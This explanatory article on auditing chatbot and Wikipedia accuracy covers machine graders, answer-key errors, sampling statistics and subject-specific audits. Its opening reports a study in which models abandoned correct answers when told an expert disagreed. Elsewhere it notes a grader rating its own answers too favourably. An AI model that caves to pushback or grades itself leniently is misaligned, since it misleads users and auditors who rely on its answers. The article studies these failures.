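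Asking a chatbot to defend its answer is a poor way to check a reviewer's judgment, because the chatbot may back down even when it was right. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), researchers told models that an expert disagreed with them. On questions in the dataset's high-confidence group, the models reversed 1,267 of 7,871 answers, and 904 of those reversals replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Accuracy fell from 89 to 83 percent.

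### How machine graders work

Specialists cannot check every claim in thousands of chatbot answers, so auditors increasingly use machine graders. For a long answer, the grader splits the text into claims and searches for evidence about each one. A language model then judges each claim against the evidence.

Google DeepMind's SAFE, the 2024 method mentioned earlier, ran up to five Google searches to check each claim. Wei and colleagues found that its verdicts matched those of paid annotators on 72 percent of about 16,000 claims. They then investigated 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76 cases and with the annotators in 19. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators. But the annotators had worked from Wikipedia instead of the whole web and were not specialists in the subjects. The researchers also did not recheck the claims on which SAFE and the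 annotators agreed, though both could have been wrong.

The search was SAFE's weak point because SAFE read only the short snippets on Google's results pages, as *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) explains. SAFE rejected a true statement that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays because the evidence was in his Wikipedia article but not in the snippets. In another case, misleading snippets led it to conclude that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations.

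Changing where a grader looks for evidence affects the count of errors more than the count of correct claims. When *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a search of Wikipedia, the new counts per answer correlated with the original counts at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) used a similar method to check encyclopedia articles that language models had written from memory. Its grader extracts up to ten claims from an article and searches using only the subject's name, so the article's wording can't influence the search. It then classes each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. For GPT-5 mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4 percent of claims were supported, 1.2 percent were refuted and 30.5 percent lacked enough evidence. A grader with only two verdicts would have combined the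 last two groups and counted nearly a third of the claims as failures.

A person then checked 99 of the grader's verdicts, 33 of each kind. The person found only 24 refuted claims in the whole sample, so at least nine of the grader's 33 "refuted" verdicts were wrong. Saeed and Razniewski say that such disagreements largely cancel out, which is true for supported claims (33 according to the grader, 37 according to the person) but not for refuted claims, the rare category that an error audit is meant to count.

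### How well graders agree with people

Many graders are stricter than people. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a machine grader and two human raters compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader marked 37.9 percent of GPT-4o's answers wrong, while people marked 28.0 percent wrong. It caught 97 percent of the wrong answers but also rejected 15 percent of the right ones, some because they were less specific than the official answer. These error rates were tolerable for GPT-4o, but they could make the grader nearly useless for a more accurate model. If they stayed the same for a model that got 5 percent of its answers wrong, the grader would mark 19 percent wrong, and three quarters of those would be right.

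Some of the disagreement comes from unclear rules, which an auditor can fix. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a human annotator rechecked 521 details of AI-written references, such as titles and dates. The grader had labelled 158 of them fabricated, and the annotator agreed on 98. The grader counted a wrong publication type as a fabrication, and did the same when a preprint's identifier was given instead of the published version's. The annotator counted both as partial matches. Leaving out those two kinds of detail raised kappa from 0.67 to 0.84.

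Agreement also depends on which person sets the standard. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators checked separate samples of claims. GPT-5.2 missed only one of the 46 claims that the second annotator found unsupported, but it flagged 12 claims that the first annotator accepted. The researchers think that GPT-5.2 applied the rule against overstatement more strictly than the first annotator did.

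Published kappas range widely. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found values mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 when models and a legal expert judged whether extracts explained court decisions, though on only 30 documents. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) reports 0.936 after dropping the answers on which its two human annotators disagreed. Those answers are probably the hardest to grade, so the figure overstates the grader's reliability.

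A grader can also favour its own answers. In *SAGE* (2025), the now obsolete GPT-3.5 marked 81 percent of its own answers correct without search and 64 percent with it. Grading against the answer key gave a score of 63. An auditor should use a different model as the grader and let it search.

Adding more graders helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two answers. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they provide about as much evidence as

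n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For ten judges, built from five small models with two sets of grading instructions each, ρ was 0.21, which gives about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but ρ was 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

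Adding weaker models does not clearly solve the problem. A panel of 11 strong and weak models provided as much evidence as 3.8 independent judges would, but its majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone. For a factual audit, a better safeguard is for a person to check a sample of the unanimous verdicts, because nobody would otherwise question them.

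*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two chatbots score nearly the same, even a small bias left after correction can produce a false winner. It recommends that reports state whether scores are raw or corrected, how large the calibration set was, and whether all the chatbots shared it. A shared set needs justification because a grader may be stricter with one chatbot's style than another's.

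### Errors in the answer key

A wrong answer key, like a reviewer's false alarm, turns a right answer into an error. One key in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, and the scoring program marked the correct answer, eight, as wrong. The program also rejected "Hazell" because the key had "James Hazell". Fixing such cases raised one model's accuracy by four points and another's by three.

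Errors in the answer key limit the score a model can get. *Jais 3* (2026) notes that this limit is about 96 percent on ArabicMMLU, a test of knowledge in Arabic. On such a test, a perfect model would be marked wrong on about one question in 25, and the difference in score between a good model and an excellent one would mostly disappear.

Models can help to find bad keys. Normally, a more capable model is more likely to match the key, so a key is suspect when stronger models match it less often than weaker ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for this pattern in the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks (standard tests that developers use to compare models). Of the items they flagged, 81 percent had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3 percent of the rest. In one faulty item, the reply marked as better said that women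 are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

Land and Bikel found that many errors entered newer benchmarks through questions copied from older ones. Others came from mechanical rules, such as treating a reply as correct because it met a length limit. Wrong keys can also raise the score of a model that has seen them. One model trained to rate answers agreed with the wrong keys 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for comparable models.

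But for most of the suspect keys, Land and Bikel relied on GPT-5.4 to decide whether the key was wrong, so models both flagged and confirmed the errors. The number of confirmed errors can depend heavily on how many models must agree. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 human judgments about which of two replies was better. One model confirmed 191 of them as errors, at least two of three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38. Human confirmation is less common. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians agreed with a model's objections to a medical key in all seven reviews, but with so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 65 percent.

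*From Small to Large* (2026) made errors in the answer key harder to confirm by instructing a second reviewer to defend it. Claude Opus 5.5 first examined 612 medical questions without seeing which models had answered them correctly, choosing its own answer to each before judging the key. The second reviewer then examined the 136 questions it flagged, and 125 flags stood. Removing those 125 questions raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points but left their order almost unchanged, so the bad keys, like a reviewer's false alarms, had affected the scores more than the ranking.

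The same audit suggests caution about questions that every model misses. There were 107 of these, and in 94 of them at least eight of the twelve models chose the same "wrong" answer. The objection to the key was upheld for 59 of those 94 questions, so most of them were faulty rather than just hard.

Auditors tend to recheck only the questions that models get wrong, which introduces a bias. As *Jais 3* acknowledges about its own audit, this misses errors in the answer key when all the models give the same wrong answer as the key. Correcting only the errors that lowered a model's score can then raise that score above the model's true accuracy. Auditors can estimate how common the undetected errors are by applying the same check to a random sample of the questions marked right.

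### Looking for errors in Wikipedia

Researchers and editors have also used language models to check encyclopedias. SIDE, an early and narrow tool from 2023, looks for Wikipedia citations that probably do not support the text and suggests replacements. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* reports that people preferred SIDE's suggestions for the 10% of citations it rated worst.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a program that helps people find contradictory statements in Wikipedia. CLAIRE takes a single fact, searches the rest of Wikipedia for conflicting passages, looks up unclear names and terms, and gives the fact a score for a person to review. It flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of those 44 (52 percent). Semnani and colleagues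 conclude that at least 3.3 percent of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another statement there, with a margin of 1.7 points at 99 percent confidence.

CLAIRE wrongly flagged 21 of about 677 consistent facts, or 3.1 percent, which is almost the same as f in the worked example. Without the human check, the reported rate would have been 6.3 percent. The program often confused people or things with the same name, and also wrongly flagged rounded numbers, translated titles and facts that were true at different times.

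The 3.3 percent is the share of statements that contradict another statement in Wikipedia, not an error rate. For example, one article dates the dukedom of Châtellerault to 1515, and a table elsewhere dates it 23 years earlier. Only the table is wrong, but both statements would count. The figure also excludes mistakes that Wikipedia makes only once or repeats consistently, because they produce no contradiction.

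In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, the Wikipedia editor Tilman Bayer (2025) describes a simpler check of articles that the site's volunteers had already reviewed for quality. Bayer asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5 with extended thinking, to find at least one error in each day's featured article for 31 days, then checked every objection and found a valid one in 28 of the 31 articles. One error was a skyscraper's floor count that a vandal had apparently changed in 2020. Another was the statement that a snooker player "required four snookers", where an earlier version had "foul shots".

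ChatGPT made 56 objections. Bayer accepted 38 (68 percent), rejected 13, and left four undecided; the remaining one did not apply. Several of the rejected objections concerned text that ChatGPT had apparently not read properly from the page. In another, ChatGPT disputed a date from a book, relying instead on an ancient historian whose text was online.

Other editors objected to the 90 percent in the headline because the month's featured articles were not a random sample of the site's best. The figure is also a share of articles, not of claims. Bayer accepted about 1.2 errors per article as real, which would be 0.6 percent of the claims in an article with 200 of them. The true number could be higher, since ChatGPT usually raised only one to three objections and nobody searched for the errors it missed.

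Models do not always review articles well. Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, used ChatGPT to review a draft article in 2025, and editors replied that its review was full of mistakes, according to 404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI*.

Bayer was also the only judge of ChatGPT's objections, and at least one of these judgments is doubtful. The article on the British fourpence, or groat, said the coin and a threepence of the same diameter "could not co-exist". ChatGPT objected that both had circulated for about ten years, and Bayer rewrote the sentence. Another editor, Wehwalt, took the original to mean only that the two coins were incompatible. Wehwalt thought the new version added a doubt that wasn't in the source, and changed it again within hours. A second reviewer could have raised this before Bayer made the change.

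## Comparing accuracy across subjects and languages

A chatbot with an overall error rate of 6 percent can still get a quarter of its legal answers wrong. This happens when legal questions are only a small part of what people ask, as in this invented example:

| Subject | Share of questions | Error rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 40% | 4% | 1.6 points |
| Science | 30% | 5% | 1.5 points |
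| History | 25% | 6% | 1.5 points |
| Law | 5% | 25% | 1.25 points |

An auditor who draws 400 questions at random from all those people ask a chatbot will get about 20 on law. If the chatbot answers five of those incorrectly, the 95 percent confidence interval for its error rate on law runs from 11 to 47 percent.

A stratified sample fixes the number of questions for each subject in advance. With 100 questions per subject and 25 wrong answers on law, the interval for the law error rate narrows to between 18 and 34 percent. To get an overall error rate, the auditor still has to weight each subject by how often people ask about it. The weighted rate is 6 percent, while the plain average of the four subjects' error rates is 10 percent.

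### How many questions a comparison needs

Comparing two subjects takes more questions than most auditors ask. If the true error rates are p₁ and p₂, the number needed for each subject is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 is the usual 95 percent standard, and the 0.84 gives the audit 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For error rates of 5 and 10 percent,

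n = 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025 ≈ 430.

| True error rates | Questions per subject |
|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 20% and 30% | about 290 |
| 5% and 20% | about 70 |

Comparing more subjects makes spurious differences more likely. Five subjects form ten pairs, so the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about one spurious difference for every two audits. Tightening the threshold to 0.5 percent per pair corrects for this, but requires about 730 questions per subject instead of 430.

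Asking each question several times helps less, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The formula for graders that make the same errors applies here too, with ρ as the correlation between answers to the same question. If 20 percent of answers are wrong overall and ρ is 0.7, a model that has missed a question once will miss it again 76 percent of the time. Asking m questions k times each is worth about

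mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

separate questions. A hundred questions asked five times produce 500 answers, but these are worth only 500/3.8, or about 130. Even an unlimited number of repeats would be worth no more than 143. An auditor who can afford 500 answers and wants to compare subjects should ask 500 different questions once each, and keep repeats for learning how often a particular mistake appears.

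### Harder questions or stricter experts

A large enough sample can show that a chatbot scores worse on law than on chemistry, but not why. The law questions may have been harder, or the lawyers who judged the answers may have been stricter than the chemists.

An early health study had both problems. *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* describes how 33 physicians from 17 specialties wrote 284 questions for ChatGPT in 2023. The same physicians also judged the answers, according to JournalFeed's *Pop Quiz for Dr. Chatbot*. If the cardiologists' questions had scored lower than the dermatologists', nobody could have said whether the chatbot, the questions or the cardiologists were responsible. On a scale from 1 to 6, median accuracy fell from 6.0 for questions rated easy to 5.5 for medium and 5.0 for hard. An auditor can allow for this by giving every subject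 the same mix of difficulties, though physicians and lawyers may have different standards for what counts as hard.

To reduce differences in strictness, every panel should use the same error taxonomy, with examples from each subject. If the subjects are close enough, having the same reviewers judge all of them is better still. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, five reviewers judged five chatbots' answers to 60 questions about nerve pain in diabetes. The same panel judged all eight clinical topics, so a low score on one topic would not have come from a harsher panel. But the study averaged fewer than eight questions per topic, which is far too few to compare topics.

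A chemist usually can't judge a contract, so distant subjects need separate panels of reviewers. The auditor can mix test answers into the ones each panel reviews, half of them known to be correct and half containing a planted error. The shares of planted errors the panel catches and of correct answers it passes can then be used in Rogan and Gladen's correction for that panel.

The most useful safeguard is a baseline, another source that answers the same questions and goes to the same reviewers without a label. Suppose the reviewers flag these shares of answers:

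| | Chemistry | Law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 5% | 12% | 7 points |
| Encyclopedia | 2% | 9% | 7 points |

The chatbot and the encyclopedia both do seven points worse on law than on chemistry, which could be because the law questions were harder or the lawyers graded more strictly. If the encyclopedia's error rate had instead been 2 percent in chemistry and 3 percent in law, six of the chatbot's seven points would probably reflect a real weakness in law. Two baselines are better than one, because a baseline may itself be unusually good or bad at one subject. Comparing two differences also takes roughly twice as many questions as comparing two scores, unless the sources tend to get the same questions wrong.

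### Wikipedia on history and medicines

Researchers who tested Wikipedia one subject at a time usually had a baseline. In *Can History Be Open Source?* (2006), the historian Roy Rosenzweig compared biographies and found clear factual errors in four of 25 Wikipedia entries. He also found errors in at least three of ten entries in Encarta, Microsoft's encyclopedia, and in one of 25 in American National Biography Online, which misdated the physicist I. I. Rabi's doctorate. Rosenzweig concluded that Wikipedia roughly matched Encarta for accuracy. More Wikipedia entries had errors than American National Biography Online entries, but if the two were equally accurate, a gap of four to one would still occur by chance about one time in three. Rosenzweig judged the entries by himself and knew where each came from.

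In 2008 the librarian Lucy Holman Rector compared nine Wikipedia history articles with their counterparts in Britannica, the *Dictionary of American History* and American National Biography Online, and found inaccuracies in eight of the Wikipedia articles. She rated Wikipedia 80 percent accurate and the other works 95 to 96 percent. The 80 percent must be a share of statements, since only one of the nine articles had no errors. Part of the apparent conflict with Rosenzweig's more favorable result may come from the topics, because he read only biographies for his count and lives are easier to get right than wars or movements, but nine articles are too few to settle the question.

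Wikipedia's main fault on medicines was omission. In 2008 Kevin Clauson and colleagues searched Wikipedia and Medscape Drug Reference, a professional database, for answers to 80 questions about drugs. Wikipedia answered 40 percent of them and Medscape 82.5 percent. The researchers found no factual errors in Wikipedia's answers, while four of Medscape's conflicted with the answer key. Wikipedia answered none of the dosage questions, while Medscape answered 90 percent. This gap reflects a policy, since Wikipedia's editors discourage dosage details, but it still matters to readers who need a dose.

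In a 2014 study with a larger sample, Jona Kräenbring and colleagues compared the German Wikipedia with two standard pharmacology textbooks on 100 drugs that medical students learn about. Where both gave the same kind of information, Wikipedia agreed with the textbooks 99.7 percent of the time, but it contained only 83.8 percent of what the textbooks had. The researchers judged 62.5 percent of the missing material irrelevant for teaching, so about 6 percent of the textbooks' information was relevant but missing from Wikipedia. A mistake that Wikipedia and the textbooks shared would have gone unnoticed.

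Wikipedia's scores of 80 percent for history and 99.7 percent for medicines don't show that it was far better on drugs, because the two teams chose different kinds of articles and checked them in different ways, six years apart. Rector's comparison with professional reference works is more helpful. Those works scored 95 percent or more on the same history topics, so the difficulty of the topics can't explain all of Wikipedia's errors. The results of the drug studies also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Clauson's team ranked Wikipedia far below Medscape when it counted missing answers, but would have ranked it level with or above Medscape if it had counted only false statements.

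### Health

Half of five chatbots' answers to health questions were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, according to BMJ Group's April 2026 press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. In the underlying study, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, Tiller, Marcon and colleagues (2026) asked each chatbot 50 questions in February 2025, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They rated 30 percent of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6 percent highly problematic, meaning that following the answer without professional advice could plausibly lead someone to harm or to an ineffective treatment.

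The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice and acknowledge that this may have made problems look more common than they are. Open-ended questions, typically ones that asked for a list, drew 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers.

The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, athletic performance and stem cells. This order is plausible because doctors have published much clearer guidance on vaccines than on ice baths. But each subject had its own two expert raters, so the nutrition experts may have been stricter. Some questions also had more settled answers than others. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists "Are hepatitis B vaccines effective?" under vaccines and "Will women ever beat men in an elite marathon?" under athletic performance. Each subject's score also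 rests on only ten questions. Five chatbots answered each one, but if one chatbot gets a question about supplements wrong, others probably will too, so the 50 answers provide much less evidence than answers to 50 separate questions would.

The listed versions were already old at the time of the test. Hedrih gives the ChatGPT version as 3.5, from November 2022, but OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT by the summer of 2024. Either the researchers tested a model that ordinary users no longer got, or they recorded the wrong one. Either way, the result is a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026.

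In a Penn State contest, 34 students and staff members submitted their own prompts about real or imaginary health problems, 212 in all, with the answers they got from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro or a small Llama model. Nine physicians judged the answers and found 76.2 percent accurate, according to the university's *Calling Doctor GPT*. Accuracy was highest in obstetrics and ear, nose and throat medicine, and lowest in internal medicine, neurology and dermatology. Contestants could win prizes for the most accurate answers or for the most harmful one, so these were not quite everyday questions. The university says the error rate is about double that of human physicians, but no physician answered the same 212 prompts, so the comparison has no proper baseline.

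Newer models have mostly been tested in very small studies. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four chatbots on 11 questions about a single wrist injury, taken from Google search trends. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four answers with an inaccurate or misleading statement, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. This difference is not decisive, because two equally accurate chatbots would differ by that much about 9 percent of the time.

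As with Wikipedia, the problem is often missing information. In *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A*, none of the 100 answers contained harmful advice or contradicted medical guidelines, but average scores for agreement with the guidelines ranged from 2.63 out of 3 for GPT-5.5 to 1.49 for Gemini. Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Kimi left out more key information.

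### Finance

In September 2026 the British company Saturn published *Artificial Authority*, a test of 18 models on 121 personal finance questions, each asked five times. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that the 17 models still in use failed 57 percent of the time. The best, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning turned on, failed 39 percent of the time. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* gives failure rates for other models, including 59 percent for Grok 4.5 and 73 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

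Saturn has an interest in the result. It sells AI software to financial advisers and had planned to launch a new product that same month, according to Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026). Its chief executive used the findings to call for regulation of the general chatbots. This is a reason to look closely at the scoring, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

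An answer passed only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. More than half of the failures were omissions. In 18.4 percent of failures, the answer left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and in 37.1 percent it was incomplete in some other way. Invented rules accounted for 6.1 percent of failures (about 3.5 percent of all answers) and outdated guidance for 2.3 percent (about 1.3 percent of all answers). Some of the false statements were serious. One mistake about pension tax could have cost a saver £17,500, and a Gemini model gave a borrower the false answer that a mortgage payment holiday would not affect their credit score.

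The all-or-nothing rule also makes it hard to interpret the results by difficulty. The models passed 54 percent of the easiest questions and 12 percent of the hardest, which involved several parts and interacting tax rules. A model that met each requirement 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass 52 percent (0.85⁴) of questions with four requirements and 12 percent (0.85¹³) of questions with 13. So the whole gap could come from the number of requirements, even if the model were no worse at each one in the hard questions. A person with a complicated tax problem does need all 13 right, but an auditor who wants to know what the model does worse on should also publish the share of requirements met.

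Asking each question five times adds less precision than the total of more than 10,000 answers suggests. Each model gave 605 answers, which at a correlation of 0.7 between repeats give about as much precision as single answers to 160 separate questions. Claude Opus 5's failure rate is therefore somewhere between about 31 and 47 percent. The 121 questions are split among debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions, inheritance tax and retirement planning, and about 20 questions per topic are enough to find alarming examples but not to rank the topics.

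### Law

In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes a September 2025 test in which researchers at the consumer organisation Which? put 40 common questions to six AI tools. The questions covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel, with one marking scheme for all four subjects. The experts who marked the answers included staff from the organisation's money and legal helplines. They scored accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, so an answer that left out a deadline would lose some points but would fail outright with Saturn.

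On legal questions, the tools often overlooked differences between the rules in each part of the United Kingdom. Gemini suggested withholding payment from a builder who had done a bad job, which could put the customer in breach of contract. Google's AI Overviews did better than Gemini on law and health, and Gemini did better on money and consumer rights. Those differences could easily be due to chance, because there were only about ten questions per subject and only 28 of the 40 questions produced an AI Overview.

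The best-known academic audit in law tested research tools for professionals. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues asked more than 200 legal questions using products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve real cases before answering. They registered their plan before the test and included questions that had false premises or concerned particular jurisdictions. The tools gave a false answer, or cited a source that did not support the answer, between 17 and 33 percent of the time. These results are two years old, and both companies may have improved their products since.

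| Subject | Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tiller and colleagues | Written to provoke bad advice | Could lead to harm or useless treatment | 50% |
| Health | Penn State | Submitted by contestants | Inaccurate, according to physicians | 24% |
| Finance | Saturn | From general knowledge to multi-part tax problems | Any required point wrong or missing | 57% |
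| Law | Magesh and colleagues | Written to test known weaknesses | False answer or unsupported citation | 17–33% |

The two health figures differ more from each other than the higher one differs from the finance figure. Ranking the subjects by this table would therefore mostly reflect differences in the auditors' definitions.

### Languages

Multilingual audits usually have different reviewers for each language, as the EBU's did, and often different questions too. The simplest way to keep the questions the same is to translate them. In the election audit by De la Fuente and colleagues, the models gave outdated or inaccurate answers to 12 percent of the voting questions in English and about 18 percent of the same questions in Spanish, though the Spanish figure is inferred from the combined rate.

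Translating the questions can introduce errors. The English "billion" is the German "Milliarde", so a translator who writes "Billion" multiplies the number by a thousand and makes the answer key wrong. A second person should translate each question back without seeing the original. People who read both languages well should judge both sets of answers, or at least a shared part of them.

A more basic weakness of translated English questions is that they still cover what English speakers ask about. Dieuwke Hupkes and Nikolay Bogoychev built the benchmark MultiLoKo in 2025 to measure how much this matters. It has 500 questions in each of 31 languages, on topics of local interest. They also had people translate the 30 non-English sets into English, and the English set into the other 30 languages.

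This design separates two kinds of failure. If a model answers a question about a Finnish tax deadline correctly in English but incorrectly in Finnish, it has the information but fails to use it in Finnish. If it answers incorrectly in both languages, it probably lacks the information. An audit that used only questions translated from English would not include the question about the deadline.

Hupkes and Bogoychev tested 11 models, and none did well. Those models are now out of date, but the finding about method should last longer. For the best models, switching between local questions and questions translated from English could change a language's score by more than 20 points, and it changed which languages looked difficult. An auditor who reports one score for Finnish should therefore say where the questions came from, and preferably report separate scores for local and translated questions.

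Kräenbring and colleagues got similar results for drug information in the German and English Wikipedias. Both editions are large and have many medical editors, so the finding is weak evidence about smaller ones.

### Where experts and answer keys are scarce

Some questions have no agreed answer, such as whether women will ever beat men in an elite marathon. To find these in advance, the auditor can have five specialists from different schools of thought answer each draft question independently. If at least four agree, the question goes into the main test. The rest go into a separate group, where reviewers judge whether the chatbot describes the disagreement fairly. Dropping these questions would hide how the chatbot handles disputed subjects. A chatbot can also make the opposite mistake of presenting a settled matter as a debate by giving unscientific claims equal weight, which Tiller and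 colleagues watched for.

Questions about local facts have correct answers, but few people know them, and they change. A question about tenants' rights in "the UK" needs separate answers for England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, so the auditor has to name the place in the question or decide in advance whether an answer must cover all four. The best reviewers are often people who deal with the rule every week, such as housing advisers or local officials. They should write the answer key from the current official text and date it. Including a wrong figure in a question is also a useful test. When Which? asked how to invest a £25,000 allowance for an Isa, a tax-free savings account, ChatGPT and Copilot did not point out that the allowance was £20,000.

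For obscure subjects, the auditor can start from records instead of experts. In 2024 Matthew Dahl and colleagues took American court cases from legal databases and asked models questions that the databases could answer, such as who wrote the opinion and which court decided the case. The researchers sampled the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts separately. They found that the models did worst on the lowest courts, whose cases people write about least, a difference that a test with only famous cases would have missed.

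Dahl and colleagues also asked questions for which they had no answer key, and looked for contradictions between repeated answers. If an auditor asks each question twice and the answers conflict for 30 percent of the questions, at least 15 percent of the answers must be wrong. The true error rate may be much higher because this method, like CLAIRE, misses consistent mistakes.

Auditors can also use invented subjects when they have no answer key. If a model gives a confident account of the abbots of a medieval abbey that never existed, an auditor can mark it wrong without being an expert. HalluLens includes a test of this kind, with made-up animals, medicines and other things. The test shows how readily a model fabricates an answer, but not how often it is right about real abbeys that only a few historians have studied. A machine grader will often find no evidence online for or against claims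 about those abbeys, so the auditor should send a sample of the claims to someone with access to the archives.

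## Repeating the audit over time

Suppose that a chatbot answers 340 of 400 questions correctly in one audit and 354 in the next, a year later. Its score has risen from 85 to 88.5 percent, and its maker will probably call this progress. But there are four possible reasons for the change:

- The source changed, because the company released a new model version or altered the search behind it.
- The facts changed, so the correct answers are no longer the same.
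- The questions leaked into the model's training texts or onto pages that it can find by searching.
- The chatbot happened to produce more of its better answers on the second occasion.

A change in the facts can lower the score of an unchanged source. In late May 2025, the broadcasters in the EBU study asked chatbots who the Pope was. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one answer. That would have been correct in March, but Francis had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot even gave the date of Francis's death.

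Chance matters even for easy questions. In December 2026, Google DeepMind published a test of how often models answer such questions correctly on every attempt. The best model scored 92.4 percent, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

These four explanations assume that the auditor used the same questions and scored them in the same way. Many repeated audits did neither.

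### Errors in Wikipedia, found and planted

In December 2005, *Nature* released the faults its reviewers had found in 42 Wikipedia entries, and Wikipedia's editors turned them into a checklist. By their own record, they had dealt with all 162 in about five weeks. Wikipedia would have scored excellently in a second audit of the same entries in February 2006, but only because its editors had worked through the list. Measuring whether Wikipedia as a whole had improved would have required a different sample of entries.

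Other researchers measured how quickly editors notice errors on their own. In 2004 Alexander Halavais, who taught communication at the University at Buffalo, put 13 errors into Wikipedia articles, and editors removed all of them within hours. The philosopher P. D. Magnus thought this result was too favourable, because Halavais had made all the changes under one identity, so an editor who caught one could look up the others.

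For a study published in 2008, Magnus used different internet addresses to insert 36 false claims into articles on long-dead philosophers. Editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours, and Magnus then removed the rest. The margin of error with 36 claims is about 16 percentage points, but the result is still far below Halavais's 13 corrections out of 13.

Errors that survive the first two days may last a long time. In 2015 Gregory Kohs, a persistent critic of Wikipedia, reported that half of the errors he had planted in 31 articles were still there after more than two months. This is probably because volunteers check recent edits closely, while older errors remain until a reader recognizes them. The two tests used different errors, so this comparison is only suggestive.

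Planting errors is harder to defend than the unobtrusive tests in libraries. A library proxy deceives one librarian, but a planted error misinforms every reader who opens the article, and volunteers must spend time removing it. Wikipedia's rules treat such edits as vandalism whatever the motive. Magnus limited the damage by choosing subjects unlikely to affect anyone's health or money and by cleaning up after two days. But people who read the articles during those two days never agreed to take part, and he had no way to tell them afterwards.

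Researchers can avoid the deception by using Wikipedia's edit history, which records when real vandals damaged an article and when someone undid the damage. Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and Kushal Dave did this in 2004 and found that editors usually repaired mass deletions within three minutes. However, this method can only time errors that someone eventually found. A vandal had apparently altered the skyscraper's floor count in 2020, and such a study would have missed that error, which Bayer came across with ChatGPT's help, for about five years.

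### Correcting a model

When an editor corrects the date of the Battle of Culloden in Wikipedia, every later reader sees the right date until somebody changes it again. When a company learns that its chatbot gave a wrong answer, its remedies are less direct. It can block the query, change which pages the search returns, add to the chatbot's standing instructions, or train the next version differently. Each of these may work for the reported question but fail when the same question is worded differently.

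The companies' responses to the test by NPR and NewsGuard, which tracks online falsehoods, show how narrow a correction can be. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports that Bing stopped producing AI summaries for the failed queries after NPR shared them with Microsoft. A user who phrases the question differently may still get a false summary. Google said it had updated some responses, and DuckDuckGo said it fixes flagged answers continuously. If NPR reran the same queries next month, the summaries would probably do better, much as Wikipedia would have if *Nature* had retested the same 42 entries.

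There is older evidence that a model that learns a fact in one form may not be able to recall it in another. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, and it was right 79 percent of the time. When they named the parent and asked for the celebrity child, it was right 33 percent of the time. Current models are much better informed, and web search helps with both kinds of question, but an auditor still shouldn't assume that a correction to one answer has carried over to other forms of the question.

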